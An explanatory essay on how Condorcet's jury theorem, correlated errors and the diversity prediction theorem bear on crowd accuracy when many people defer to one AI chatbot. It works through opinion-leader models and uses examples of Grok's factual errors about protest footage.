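# Crowd accuracy and correlated errors when millions of people consult one AI

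## Why a crowd can be right when its members often are not

A large group of people can answer a question more accurately than most of its members could alone. This is popularly known as the wisdom of crowds, and the mathematics behind it dates to the eighteenth century. It works only if the members' errors do not all lean the same way, since a crowd outvotes a mistake only when enough of its members have not made it. Chatbots built on large language models make this condition harder to meet. Very many people now take their questions to a handful of such systems, and those who accept a wrong answer from the same system make the same mistake.

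A dispute over television footage shows the problem on a small scale. On 18 October 2025, demonstrators gathered across the United States for the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, and MSNBC broadcast aerial pictures of a very large crowd in Boston. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, repeatedly dated the footage to 2017 before eventually correcting itself. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, of the BBC's verification desk, reported that the error probably came from a correction drafted by an experimental AI contributor to Community Notes, the scheme through which volunteers add context to posts on X. The volunteers had not approved the draft, and none of the three links it listed, all about protests in 2017, supported the claim. Influencers who backed Trump circulated screenshots of Grok's answer as proof that the protesters were inflating their numbers, and Senator Ted Cruz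 made the same false accusation. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, confirmed through a television monitoring service that MSNBC had shown the pictures on the day of the protests, and five local stations had carried similar views.

Such errors can also have the opposite political slant. A month earlier, Grok and a number of users had wrongly said that a police video of the "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London showed a 2020 anti-lockdown protest, according to Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025).

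Suppose a million people each have an opinion about the date of the Boston footage, and each is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. How likely is it that most of them are right, and how does that change if many of them asked the same chatbot?

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, answered the first of these questions in 1785. His theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of them correct. Nobody voted on the Boston footage, but the theorem also covers collective beliefs, so "the majority" can mean what most people think.

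The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem in its modern form, with two premises:

- **Independence.** One person's being right or wrong gives no information about whether anyone else is right or wrong.
- **Competence.** Every person has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.

It follows that the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group becomes very large.

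Three people are enough to show the first effect. If each is right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. A majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is better than any one of the three. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, worked out the figures for larger groups. The table gives some of their figures and adds a bottom row that follows by symmetry.

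| Competence of each person (p) | 1 person | 11 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.247 | 0.021 | almost 0 |

The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. Independent judgments of equal competence behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The share of correct results can be far from p after a few tosses, but it settles close to p after many. At p = 0.6, the majority is wrong only if the share of correct answers falls more than 10 percentage points below the expected 60 percent. With 11 people, the standard deviation of that share is about 15 points, so such a drop is not unusual. With 101 people, the standard deviation is about 5 points. With 1,001, it is about 1.5, and the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a billion.

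The steady rise in accuracy as the group grows has a less familiar explanation. When two people join a group of odd size, they can overturn its majority only if the vote was split by one and both newcomers side with the minority. They correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one, in the ratio p to 1 − p. At p = 0.6 that ratio is three to two, so each added pair makes the group more accurate on balance, though by less than the pair before.

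If p is below one half, the same arithmetic makes the majority less likely to be right as the crowd grows, as the bottom row of the table shows. Even if each member is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large enough crowd is almost certainly wrong. In the middle row, where p = 0.51, the majority of a thousand people has only a 0.737 probability of being right, so a barely competent public needs to be very large before its majority deserves much trust.

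Under the theorem, individual members do not become more accurate as the crowd grows. At p = 0.6, about four in ten are wrong however large the crowd, so visible disagreement is normal even when the crowd is working well. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes this point about the reverse case, in which one person consults many AIs. With 20 independent advisers who are each right nine times in ten, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet the user sees at least two advisers on each side about 61 percent of the time. When the advisers are unanimous, the user cannot tell from their agreement alone whether they are all right or all wrong.

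List and Goodin proved a version of the result for any number of options, in which the most popular option wins. Each person need not be right more than half the time, only more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If each of 1,001 voters chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option gets the most votes with probability 0.965.

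Whether the Boston footage dates from 2025 is a yes-or-no question, but other questions call for an estimate, such as how many people stood on Boston Common (the organisers put it at 125,000). The natural summary of a crowd's estimates is their average. By the law of large numbers, this average converges on the true value if the estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct in expectation. Correctness in expectation, which takes the place of competence here, means that overestimates and underestimates balance out. This is a demanding assumption, and adding more people does not help when it fails. If everyone's estimate is 20,000 too high because of something they all read, the average is 20,000 too high as well. A majority vote is less sensitive in one respect, because a shared push towards error does not harm the result until it changes enough people's answers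 to tip the majority.

### Questions with a correct answer

This reasoning applies only when a question has a correct answer that does not depend on what the group thinks or how it decides. The date of a film easily meets this condition, but other questions fail it or do not clearly meet it. List and Goodin describe two views of democracy that differ on whether voting meets it. Epistemic democrats see voting as a way to find an answer that was already correct. Pure procedural democrats hold that no such answer exists and that the outcome is right because a fair procedure produced it. Jury theorems apply only under the first view.

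Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorems' usefulness in politics depends largely on how the question is worded. They are replying to critics who have concluded that the theorems are of no use there because people disagree about values. Asking British voters whether they *prefer* to remain in the European Union asks for a preference, while asking whether membership is *better for the UK* seems to call for a judgment that can be true or false. The 2016 referendum used the word "should", and whether there is a fact about what a country should do depends on one's views in moral philosophy.

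We need not settle that here, because most political disputes contain a part that anyone would call factual. Whether the "No Kings" marchers had a just cause is at least partly a question of value. When someone filmed the crowd, how large it was, and whether a broadcaster passed off old pictures as new are questions of fact, even though people's politics strongly influence their answers. Similarly, a tax proposal's likely effects on revenue and employment are factual questions, however hard they are to forecast, while how much each effect matters is a question of value. The jury theorem applies only to the factual part. If a million people share an error about the effects of a tax, the crowd becomes less accurate, whereas their coming to share a taste for lower taxes may be a concern for other reasons.

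### Why people who never meet can still err together

Of the two premises, a shared AI most directly threatens independence. The theorem needs *probabilistic* independence, meaning that one person's being right does not change the odds that another is right. This is easily confused with *causal* independence, meaning that one vote does not influence another. A secret ballot secures only the causal kind, by preventing voters from seeing and copying each other's votes. Two people who never influence each other may still lack probabilistic independence, because something else may influence them both.

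A third factor like this is called a *common cause*. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) gives the example of jurors who view a defendant more leniently in sunny weather. The encyclopedia's list includes shared evidence, such as the testimony of the same witness, shared language, concepts and methods, and circumstances like noise or heat. The resulting correlations are usually positive. If one juror is right, that suggests the witness was honest and the room bearable, so the other jurors are more likely to be right too. Likewise, if one juror is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong.

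A hypothetical case shows how much this can matter. Suppose jurors are right with probability 0.7 in a cool courtroom and 0.5 in a hot one, and half of all days are hot. Over the year, each juror is right with probability 0.6, as in the table above. The jurors never talk to each other, but if one is right, the day is slightly more likely to be cool, so the chance that a second is right rises from 0.600 to about 0.617. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.04, where 1 means they always err together. Yet a jury of 1,001 would be right only about three times in four, because it would be almost certainly right on cool days and no better than a coin toss on hot ones. If the jurors' errors were independent, the jury would be wrong less than once in a billion trials.

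Once the temperature is known, the jurors in this example are independent again, so on a hot day, knowing that one juror erred doesn't help predict whether the next will. This is *conditional independence*. It follows from a general rule, which Dietrich and Spiekermann take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, that things which do not influence each other are independent given their common causes. Conditional independence is a much more believable assumption about real people than unconditional independence, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because a majority can then do no better than the shared circumstances allow.

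People can agree and still be independent in the sense the theorem requires. Competent people tend to give the same answer because it is true. The theorem requires that one person's being right does not make it more likely that another is right. Two people who both date the Boston film correctly may have reached the answer separately. To find out whether a crowd's errors are correlated, one has to look at many questions and see whether people tend to miss the same ones.

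An AI that people consult in private is another common cause. *Bridging Dependence*, a paper of September 2026, states Condorcet's assumption as a requirement that voters not be influenced by each other "or by any external factors". Two people who each ask a chatbot about the same film, alone and at home, meet the first half of that requirement but not the second. If the chatbot gives both of them the same wrong verdict (a stated conclusion, as opposed to the evidence for it) and both accept it, their errors coincide just as they would if one had copied the other. In the extreme case, where most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader.

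Newspapers, textbooks and search engines also influence many people's beliefs at once, so a public of perfectly independent minds has never existed and is not a fair baseline for comparison. A chatbot differs in that it will give a verdict on almost any specific question. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined Grok's replies to users who asked it to verify posts on X in January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok called 40 percent true and 38 percent false, gave a mixed judgment on 20 percent and declined to judge only 2 percent.

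Correlated errors are a problem even when the AI is not unusually poor. Wack and Warren cite an earlier comparison on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. When three fact-checkers disagree, they are at least making some of their mistakes separately. Maldita.es' *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a test with the University of Jaén, found that Grok answered about four in ten of 766 queries wrongly when asked about 46 viral items from the 2026 football World Cup. However, different systems do not always fail on the same item. Grok insisted in September 2026 that an altered photograph of a White House dinner was authentic, but ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), so the mistake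 was shared among people who relied on Grok rather than among everyone who relied on an AI.

The number of people in this position is only roughly known. Mantzarlis (2026) estimates in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok to check something each day. About a quarter of US adults use a chatbot daily, but only 13 percent use one to get news, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 percent of US respondents said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Across 48 markets, weekly use for news has risen from 7 to 10 percent, according to the University of Oxford, citing its Reuters Institute's annual survey. These figures measure use, not trust, and someone who asks a chatbot may well disbelieve the reply. On most political facts, then, the people who adopt an AI's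 verdict are probably still a minority, and the rest judge by other means. How much a wrong verdict damages the majority view depends on the size of that minority and on how the others divide.

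## How a majority changes when part of it follows one AI

A majority can still be right when the AI is wrong, if few enough people adopt its answer. We can work out how few with an older model, in which some voters replace their own view with that of a shared *opinion leader*, such as a pundit or a party leader. *Bridging Dependence* credits an early version to Boland, Proschan and Tong, who in 1989 assumed the leader was exactly as accurate as the voters. Berg extended it in 1994 to votes of unequal weight. Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of many minds*, then allowed the leader to be more or less accurate than the voters. This last version suits an AI, which has no vote and may be much more accurate than the people who consult it.

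### The model and its threshold

The model has three parameters. Competence, p, is still the probability that a person judging alone is right. The AI's accuracy, a, is the probability that its verdict is right. The deference rate, d, is the probability that a person adopts the verdict instead of judging alone, which in a large crowd is also the share of people who defer. Everyone who defers gets the same verdict, and everyone else judges independently. People are equally likely to defer whether the verdict is right or wrong.

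On a question with two possible answers, if the AI is right, everyone who defers is right, and so is a fraction p of the others. Each person is then right with probability d + (1 − d)p. If the AI is wrong, everyone who defers is wrong, and each person is right with probability (1 − d)p. Within each case, people's judgments are independent, as the jurors' were once we knew the temperature of the courtroom, so the law of large numbers applies to each case separately. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, prove a much more general jury theorem by splitting the problem in the same way.

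When the AI is right, a large crowd of competent people is almost certainly right too, because deference only enlarges a majority that already existed. When the AI is wrong, the majority is still right only if (1 − d)p is greater than one half, so d must be below 1 − 1/(2p).

| Competence of each person (p) | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference rate above which a wrong verdict tips the majority | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

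These thresholds are low because the majority among competent people is often narrow. At p = 0.6, the right answer leads by 60 to 40. Six of every ten people who defer to a wrong verdict would otherwise have been right, so if a sixth of the crowd defers, ten percentage points move from the right answer to the wrong one and the vote is tied at 50 to 50.

Below the threshold, a very large crowd is almost certainly right even when the AI is wrong. Above it, the crowd is right when the AI is right and wrong when the AI is wrong, so the crowd's accuracy is exactly a. This can happen even if most people think for themselves. At p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, for example, four in five people ignore the AI, but the majority is still wrong whenever the AI is.

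In a Pew survey, 13 percent of US adults said they get news from chatbots. If all of them adopted the same wrong answer and everyone else were right with probability 0.6, about 52 percent of the public would still be right. If that probability were 0.55, only about 48 percent would be right, and the majority would be wrong. It is extreme to assume that all chatbot news users consult one system and that all of them believe it, but the example shows how much the majority depends on how often everyone else is right.

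When a question has more than two options, a smaller share of people deferring to the AI can be enough to change the result. Karge and colleagues express the threshold in terms of Δ, the correct option's lead over its strongest rival among people judging alone. The correct option still wins as long as d is below Δ/(1 + Δ). With two options, Δ is 2p − 1 and the formula gives the same thresholds as the table. In the earlier example with three options, people chose the correct one with probability 0.40 and the runner-up with probability 0.35. An AI that wrongly recommends the runner-up changes the result once about 5 percent of people defer to it. If it recommends the third option, which had probability 0.25, about 13 percent must defer.

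The model simplifies by treating everyone alike. When the AI is wrong, the majority's answer depends on the competence of the people who do not defer. If those who defer would have judged worse than average alone, the rest are better than average, and the crowd can tolerate somewhat more deference, but only to a limited extent. With 30 percent deferring, the others must be right more than 71 percent of the time for the majority to be right. In a crowd whose average competence is 0.6, that would require the people who defer to be right less than a third of the time when judging alone.

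### Better individuals, a worse crowd

Suppose each person alone is right with probability p = 0.6, the AI is right with probability a = 0.9, and a fraction d = 0.3 of people adopt its verdict. A person is then right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 when the AI is right, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 when it is wrong. The overall probability that a person is right is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.69.

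With 30 percent of people following the AI, the average person answers 69 percent of questions correctly instead of 60 percent. But the accuracy of a very large crowd's majority falls from nearly 100 percent to about 90 percent, because the share following the AI is well above the threshold of 17 percent. The questions the majority gets wrong are the same ones the AI gets wrong.

Whether a group gains or loses depends on its size:

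| | 1 person | 11 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges alone | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
| Three in ten follow the AI | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.905 | 0.900 |

When eleven people judge alone, their majority is wrong about a quarter of the time, so an AI that is wrong only a tenth of the time can help them a lot. It can offer almost no improvement to a thousand people judging alone. Having some members follow the AI makes the majority more accurate in groups of fewer than about 45 people and less accurate in larger ones. At about 45, the majority is right roughly 91 percent of the time with or without the AI.

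The second row is also an exception to the rule that larger groups do better. With three in ten deferring, accuracy peaks at a group size of 33 and then falls slowly towards 0.90. A small group sometimes outvotes a wrong AI verdict by luck, because fewer members than usual defer or more of the others are right. When the AI is wrong, this happens 29 percent of the time in a group of 11 and almost never in a group of 1,001.

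Changing the deference rate while keeping p and a fixed shows where the damage occurs:

| Deference rate (d) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Very large crowd | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As more people defer to the AI, the average person becomes steadily more accurate. In a very large crowd, the majority's accuracy stays the same until deference reaches the threshold, drops there, and falls no further as deference increases. If everyone defers, the majority is no more accurate than any one person.

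This creates a conflict between private and collective interest. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time and cares only about being right should defer to an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. No single person's decision changes the majority, but together their decisions do. Mulligan (2024) modeled a related trade-off, in which a leader's influence makes voters both more competent and more dependent on each other. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) reports that Mulligan found it is never best for the leader to exert unlimited influence.

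The trade-off is much worse when the AI is less accurate. If a = 0.6, the AI is only as accurate as a person. With d still at 0.3, the average person is still right 60 percent of the time, but the accuracy of a very large crowd drops from near certainty to 60 percent. If a is only 0.55, the average person is right 58.5 percent of the time and the majority 55 percent, so the crowd is less accurate than its average member.

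All these losses are relative to a crowd whose members err independently. A real public's errors are already correlated, so it has less collective accuracy to lose. On questions that most people get wrong unaided, deferring to a good AI can make the majority's answer correct.

### The share who defer matters, not the number of users

When a million people defer to a wrong verdict, the effect on the majority depends on their share of the population. Suppose everyone else is right with probability p = 0.6. In a country of ten million, the million who defer are a tenth of the population, and 54 percent of people are still right. In a country of three million, they are a third, and only 40 percent are right.

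Crowd size also matters, but only when the deference rate is below the threshold, which is one sixth at p = 0.6. Above that, no crowd is large enough to be reliable when the AI is wrong. At a deference rate of 0.15, each person is right with probability 0.51 when the AI is wrong. The majority of a crowd of 1,001 is then right with probability 0.737, as in the table for Condorcet's theorem, and the majority of a crowd of a million is almost certain to be right. Karge and colleagues derive a bound on how many people are enough for a given level of reliability. For 95 percent reliability at p = 0.6, even when the AI is wrong, their simplest formula gives about 150 people with no deference, 940 with 10 percent and 15,000 with 15 percent. The formula is cautious, so smaller crowds would be enough in practice.

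The deference rate excludes people who consult the AI but disbelieve it, and people who reach the same answer by themselves. In the worked example, about 71 percent of people agree with the AI on an average question, but only 30 percent defer to it. Most of the remaining agreement occurs because people and the AI are both usually right. Measuring how often people and an AI give the same answer would therefore greatly overstate deference.

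### How little correlation it takes

Much of the literature on jury theorems describes dependence in terms of correlation, and *Bridging Dependence* translates the opinion-leader model into those terms. It starts with the *covariance* of two people's results, which is the probability that both are right minus what that probability would be if their results were independent. In this model, two people's results are linked only if both defer, which happens with probability d². They then share a single verdict, whose variance is a(1 − a). The covariance is therefore d²a(1 − a), which does not depend on the two people's own competence.

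The correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the variance of one person's results. In the worked example, the covariance is 0.3² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081. Each person is right with probability 0.69, so the variance is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, and r is about 0.04. If the AI were only as accurate as a person (a = p), r would equal d², or 0.09 here. A more accurate AI produces less correlation at the same deference rate, but the threshold for tipping the majority stays the same.

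The crowd's accuracy falls from near certainty to 0.90 at a correlation of 0.04, a level that would be hard to notice in everyday life and that most people would call negligible. With p = 0.6 and a = 0.9, the deference rate reaches the tipping point at an even lower correlation, r = 0.011.

The correlation alone does not determine how large the damage is, though. The jurors in the hot and cool courtroom had much the same correlation but fared worse, because conditions were bad for all of them on half of all days, while the AI is wrong on one question in ten. Suppose instead that people are right with probability 0.8 on their own, with a and d as in the worked example. The correlation rises to about 0.06, but 56 percent of people are still right when the AI is wrong, so a very large crowd loses no accuracy. *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* (Kaniovski, 2009)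 also proves that, for juries of any size, there are patterns of voting in which the majority's accuracy does not depend on the correlation between pairs of jurors.

Correlation can still do serious harm in small groups. Kaniovski and Zaigraev study juries in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation, r, and there is no additional dependence among three or more jurors. By their formula, three jurors who are each right with probability 0.6 reach the right verdict by majority with probability 0.648 − 0.144r. If r is above one third, the majority is right less often than a single juror. Adding jurors can also make such a jury less accurate, which never happens when competent jurors are independent.

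Kaniovski and Zaigraev's formula does not apply to a nation sharing an AI. For its probabilities to remain valid, the correlation must shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the jury. In a jury of 1,001 it could be no more than about 0.002, compared with 0.04 in the worked example. They therefore recommend the model for committees and expert groups, where everyone is on an equal footing, and not for electorates, where dependence may be stronger and may come from a single source.

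### Why one source is worse than many

Some crowds become almost infallible as they grow, even though many of their members are correlated. Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds if the average covariance between voters is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this result to many other voting rules and to averages of estimates. Its central condition is that the average covariance over all pairs of people must approach zero as the population grows. Individual voters may be erratic, provided their average variance grows more slowly than the population.

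The reason is how much the share of correct answers varies from question to question. In a crowd of n people, the variance of that share is approximately the average variance of one person's results divided by n, plus the average covariance between pairs. The first term shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows, because individual chance errors cancel out. The second term does not depend on n, so if the average covariance stays at some fixed level, adding more people cannot bring the variance below that level.

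When many people consult one AI, the average covariance between their answers can stay the same as the crowd grows. In the worked example, it is 0.0081 in a crowd of a thousand and in a crowd of a billion, so the standard deviation of the share of correct answers never falls below 9 percentage points. This variation reflects the difference between most questions, where the share is 72 percent, and the rest, where it is 42 percent.

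Local advisers affect the majority differently than a single AI does. Suppose a million people live in a thousand towns of equal size, each with its own adviser. Each adviser is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and 30 percent of the townspeople defer. The answers of two people in the same town have the same covariance as before, but only about one pair in a thousand shares a town, so the average covariance over all pairs is about 0.000008. The share of correct answers is almost always within one percentage point of 69 percent, and the majority is practically always right. These people defer as much as the users of the single AI, their advisers are as accurate, and the average person is right as often.

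Pivato proves a general version of this for social networks. If people's errors correlate only with those of their direct contacts, a growing crowd still becomes reliable as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. This holds even for many networks with a few extremely well-connected members. The condition fails when people defer to a single AI, because each of them shares errors with all the others, and their number grows in proportion to the population.

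Two or three AIs would be enough to undo most of the damage if their errors were independent. If the 30 percent who defer were split evenly between two such AIs, the majority would be wrong only when both AIs were, and a very large crowd would be right 99 percent of the time. With three, it would be right 99.9 percent of the time, because even one correct verdict out of three would leave 52 percent of people with the right answer. These results depend on the errors being independent, which may not be true of real AI models. Karge and colleagues point out that several leaders who always agree are equivalent to one.

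Pivato's condition guarantees success, but a crowd can succeed without meeting it. With p = 0.6, a = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the average covariance is 0.0009 at any crowd size, which violates the condition. The share of correct answers still varies between 54 and 64 percent, but it stays above half. Covariance can also be negative, when people tend to be right on different occasions, and this makes the crowd more reliable. Pivato credits Ladha with an argument for a free press on these grounds, since exposure to varied information and opposing opinions keeps people's errors from becoming correlated.

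### Can people follow a leader and stay independent?

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that voters can follow a common leader and still be independent, and that deference can even improve a majority by making its members more competent. He disagrees with some theorists who have held that influence by itself makes the jury theorem inapplicable. If Estlund is right, a shared AI might be much less of a problem than the model suggests.

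Estlund first points out that people can agree and still be independent in the theorem's sense. If two people always follow a leader who is never wrong, learning that one of them was right doesn't change the probability that the other was right, which was already 1. Likewise, in the opinion-leader model, the covariance d²a(1 − a) is zero when the leader is never wrong (a = 1).

Estlund constructs an example with two voters and a leader who is sometimes wrong. The leader is right with probability 0.8. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 and agrees with the leader with probability 0.6. Both voters are right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so they are independent of each other even though each agrees with the leader more often than by chance.

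In the example, the two voters tend to be right on different occasions when the leader is right, and are either both right or both wrong when the leader is wrong. These tendencies cancel out exactly, so the voters are independent overall. Estlund concedes that it is hard to imagine what would cause this balance in real voting, and offers a second example in which the voters are supposed to be independent whether the leader is right or wrong, as well as overall.

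The figures in that second example do not support this. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so two independent voters would both be right with probability 0.25, but the published probabilities give 0.2375. No choice of numbers could fix this, because if voters are independent once we know whether the leader is right, and are more likely to be right when the leader is, their results must be correlated overall, for the same reason that the jurors' were.

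If people are more likely to be right when the AI is right, their errors can be independent overall only if they offset each other within the cases where the AI is right or within those where it is wrong. In a large crowd, errors can offset each other only slightly. If two people are always right on opposite occasions, a third cannot be the opposite of both. In a group of n people, the average correlation between pairs cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.001 for 1,001 people. A very large crowd can therefore be independent only if its members are equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. People who defer to the AI regardless of whether its verdict is good don't meet this condition.

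Estlund distinguishes "blind" deference, where people are no better than chance at choosing when to agree with the leader, from deference in which they use some judgment of their own. Blind partial deference breaks independence in all but a few special cases. Estlund therefore objects to the moral Owen drew from an opinion-leader model published in 1983 under the subtitle "Think for Yourself, John". In Estlund's view, voters may do better by following a leader if they can tell to some extent when not to.

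Estlund proposes a test for how much wisdom is enough. It applies when the leader and voters are each right at least half the time and each voter agrees with the leader at least half the time. To pass, each voter must be right at least as often as they agree with the leader. This is too lenient as a test of independence. At p = 0.6, a = 0.9 and d = 0.1, people are right 63 percent of the time and agree with the AI 62.2 percent of the time, so they pass even though their errors are slightly correlated. Estlund would attribute any remaining correlation to some further influence, but this model includes no further influence.

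The test does measure something more useful, namely whether at least half of people, on average, resist the AI's error on the questions it gets wrong. People pass if they are right at least as often as they agree with the AI. When the AI is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so any difference between the two rates must come from the questions it gets wrong. On those questions, everyone is either right or in agreement with the AI, so passing requires at least half of the answers to be right. In the opinion-leader model, this is the same threshold as before. In the worked example, people agree with the AI 70.6 percent of the time and are right 69 percent of the time, so they narrowly fail the test, and the majority is wrong whenever the AI is wrong.

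So wise deference, which Estlund appeals to, can still keep the majority reliable, even though it doesn't keep people's answers independent. Suppose people in the worked example still defer 30 percent of the time overall, but only 15 percent of the time when the AI's verdict is wrong and about 32 percent when it is right. Then 51 percent of them are right even when the AI is wrong, and a sufficiently large crowd is again right almost every time. To achieve this, people would have to be about twice as willing to accept a right verdict as a wrong one, without being told which verdicts are right.

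## What happens to the average of many estimates

When a question calls for a number, such as how many people stood on Boston Common, a person can move part of the way toward an AI's answer. Someone who would have guessed 60,000 may settle on 80,000 after a chatbot answers 100,000. Each such revision shifts the crowd's average a little, whereas the result of a majority vote changes only if enough people switch their answers.

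### The diversity prediction theorem

The social scientist Scott Page calls this algebra the diversity prediction theorem. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, writes it as:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The crowd's squared error is the squared difference between the mean estimate and the truth. The average individual squared error is the squared difference between each person's estimate and the truth, averaged over everyone. Diversity here means the variance of the estimates around their mean, not differences in people's backgrounds or ways of thinking.

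The proof splits one person's error into two parts. If T is the truth, m is the mean estimate and x is that person's estimate, the error x − T is the sum of (x − m) and (m − T). Its square is (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T). Averaged over everyone, the first term is the diversity, the second is the crowd's squared error, and the third is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average individual squared error therefore equals the crowd's squared error plus diversity. Romaniega (2023) treats this result as a case of Pythagoras's theorem, with the two parts of the error as perpendicular sides.

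Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 122. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 484, which average 328. Their mean is 104, so the crowd's squared error is 16, and the diversity is 312. Page applies the theorem to guesses of an animal's weight that the statistician Francis Galton collected from a livestock fair. The average individual squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. A typical guess missed by about 54 pounds, but the average of all the guesses missed by less than one.

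In the 1990s, the computer scientists Krogh and Vedelsby derived the same formula for groups of neural networks that pool their outputs. Their paper, *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, calls the diversity term "ambiguity" and notes that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

The theorem is an identity, so it holds for every set of estimates, even if the people making them are incompetent, have copied each other or have asked the same chatbot. It guarantees only that the squared error of the crowd's average is smaller than the average squared error of its members, unless everyone gives the same estimate. The best member may still be more accurate than the crowd.

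Even this guarantee depends on the measure of error. The LessWrong forum post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* points out that averaging can lose its advantage if large misses are penalized only a little more than small ones. Suppose the truth is 100, two people guess 100 and 60, and the penalty is the square root of the distance from the truth. Their penalties are 0 and 6.3, which average about 3.2, but the penalty for their mean guess of 80 is 4.5.

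### Why more diversity need not mean less error

The theorem implies that a more diverse crowd is more accurate only if the average individual error stays fixed as diversity rises, and usually both change together. People often overlook this condition because of the minus sign, and read the theorem as proof that diversity improves accuracy. If the person who guessed 122 in the example above had said 152 instead, diversity would have risen from 312 to 872, but the average individual squared error would have risen more, from 328 to 1,068. The crowd's squared error would therefore have risen from 16 to 196.

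Reia and Fontanari make this objection in *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) and found forecasting data in which a wider spread of estimates went with a larger crowd error. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) found no significant link between the two in its experiments.

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that disagreement helps if it does not make the individual networks worse. They tried to create disagreement by training five networks on partly different examples, which left each network with fewer examples to learn from. In the runs they show, the group's error was the same whether they withheld 40 of 200 examples from each network or none. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it.

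*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes the spread of estimates from how weakly the members' errors correlate across many questions. Douven collected probability estimates from 15 language models and trained a simple statistical model to combine them. The statistical model tended to give more weight to language models whose errors were less correlated with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and almost no extra weight to those that were more accurate individually. Uncorrelated errors can therefore be useful, even though a wide spread on any one question doesn't guarantee a benefit.

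### Moving part of the way towards an AI

Suppose everyone moves a fraction w of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, where w ranges from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). The distance between any two people's estimates is then multiplied by 1 − w, so diversity is multiplied by (1 − w)². The crowd's mean also moves a fraction w of the way to the AI's estimate.

In the following example, the truth is 100, the crowd's mean is 104 and the standard deviation of the estimates is 30, so diversity is 900. Everyone then moves their estimate halfway to the AI's (w = 0.5).

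| AI's estimate | Crowd's mean | Crowd's squared error | Diversity | Average individual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 104 | 16 | 900 | 916 |
| 80 | 92 | 64 | 225 | 289 |
| 90 | 97 | 9 | 225 | 234 |
| 100 | 102 | 4 | 225 | 229 |
| 104 | 104 | 16 | 225 | 241 |
| 110 | 107 | 49 | 225 | 274 |

In every row, individuals are much more accurate with the AI than without it. The crowd's average improves when the AI's estimate is 90 or 100 and gets worse when it is 80 or 110. An estimate of 90 is further from the truth than the crowd's original average, but it errs in the opposite direction, so the errors partly cancel. An estimate of 110 is as far off as 90 but errs in the same direction as the crowd, and it triples the crowd's squared error.

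The general condition follows from the new mean. Let b be the crowd's original error (its mean minus the truth, here +4) and g the AI's error. After everyone has moved, the crowd's error is (1 − w)b + wg, and the crowd is worse off if this is larger in size than b. That happens in two cases:

- The AI errs in the same direction as the crowd, and by more.
- The AI errs in the opposite direction, by more than (2 − w)/w times the crowd's error.

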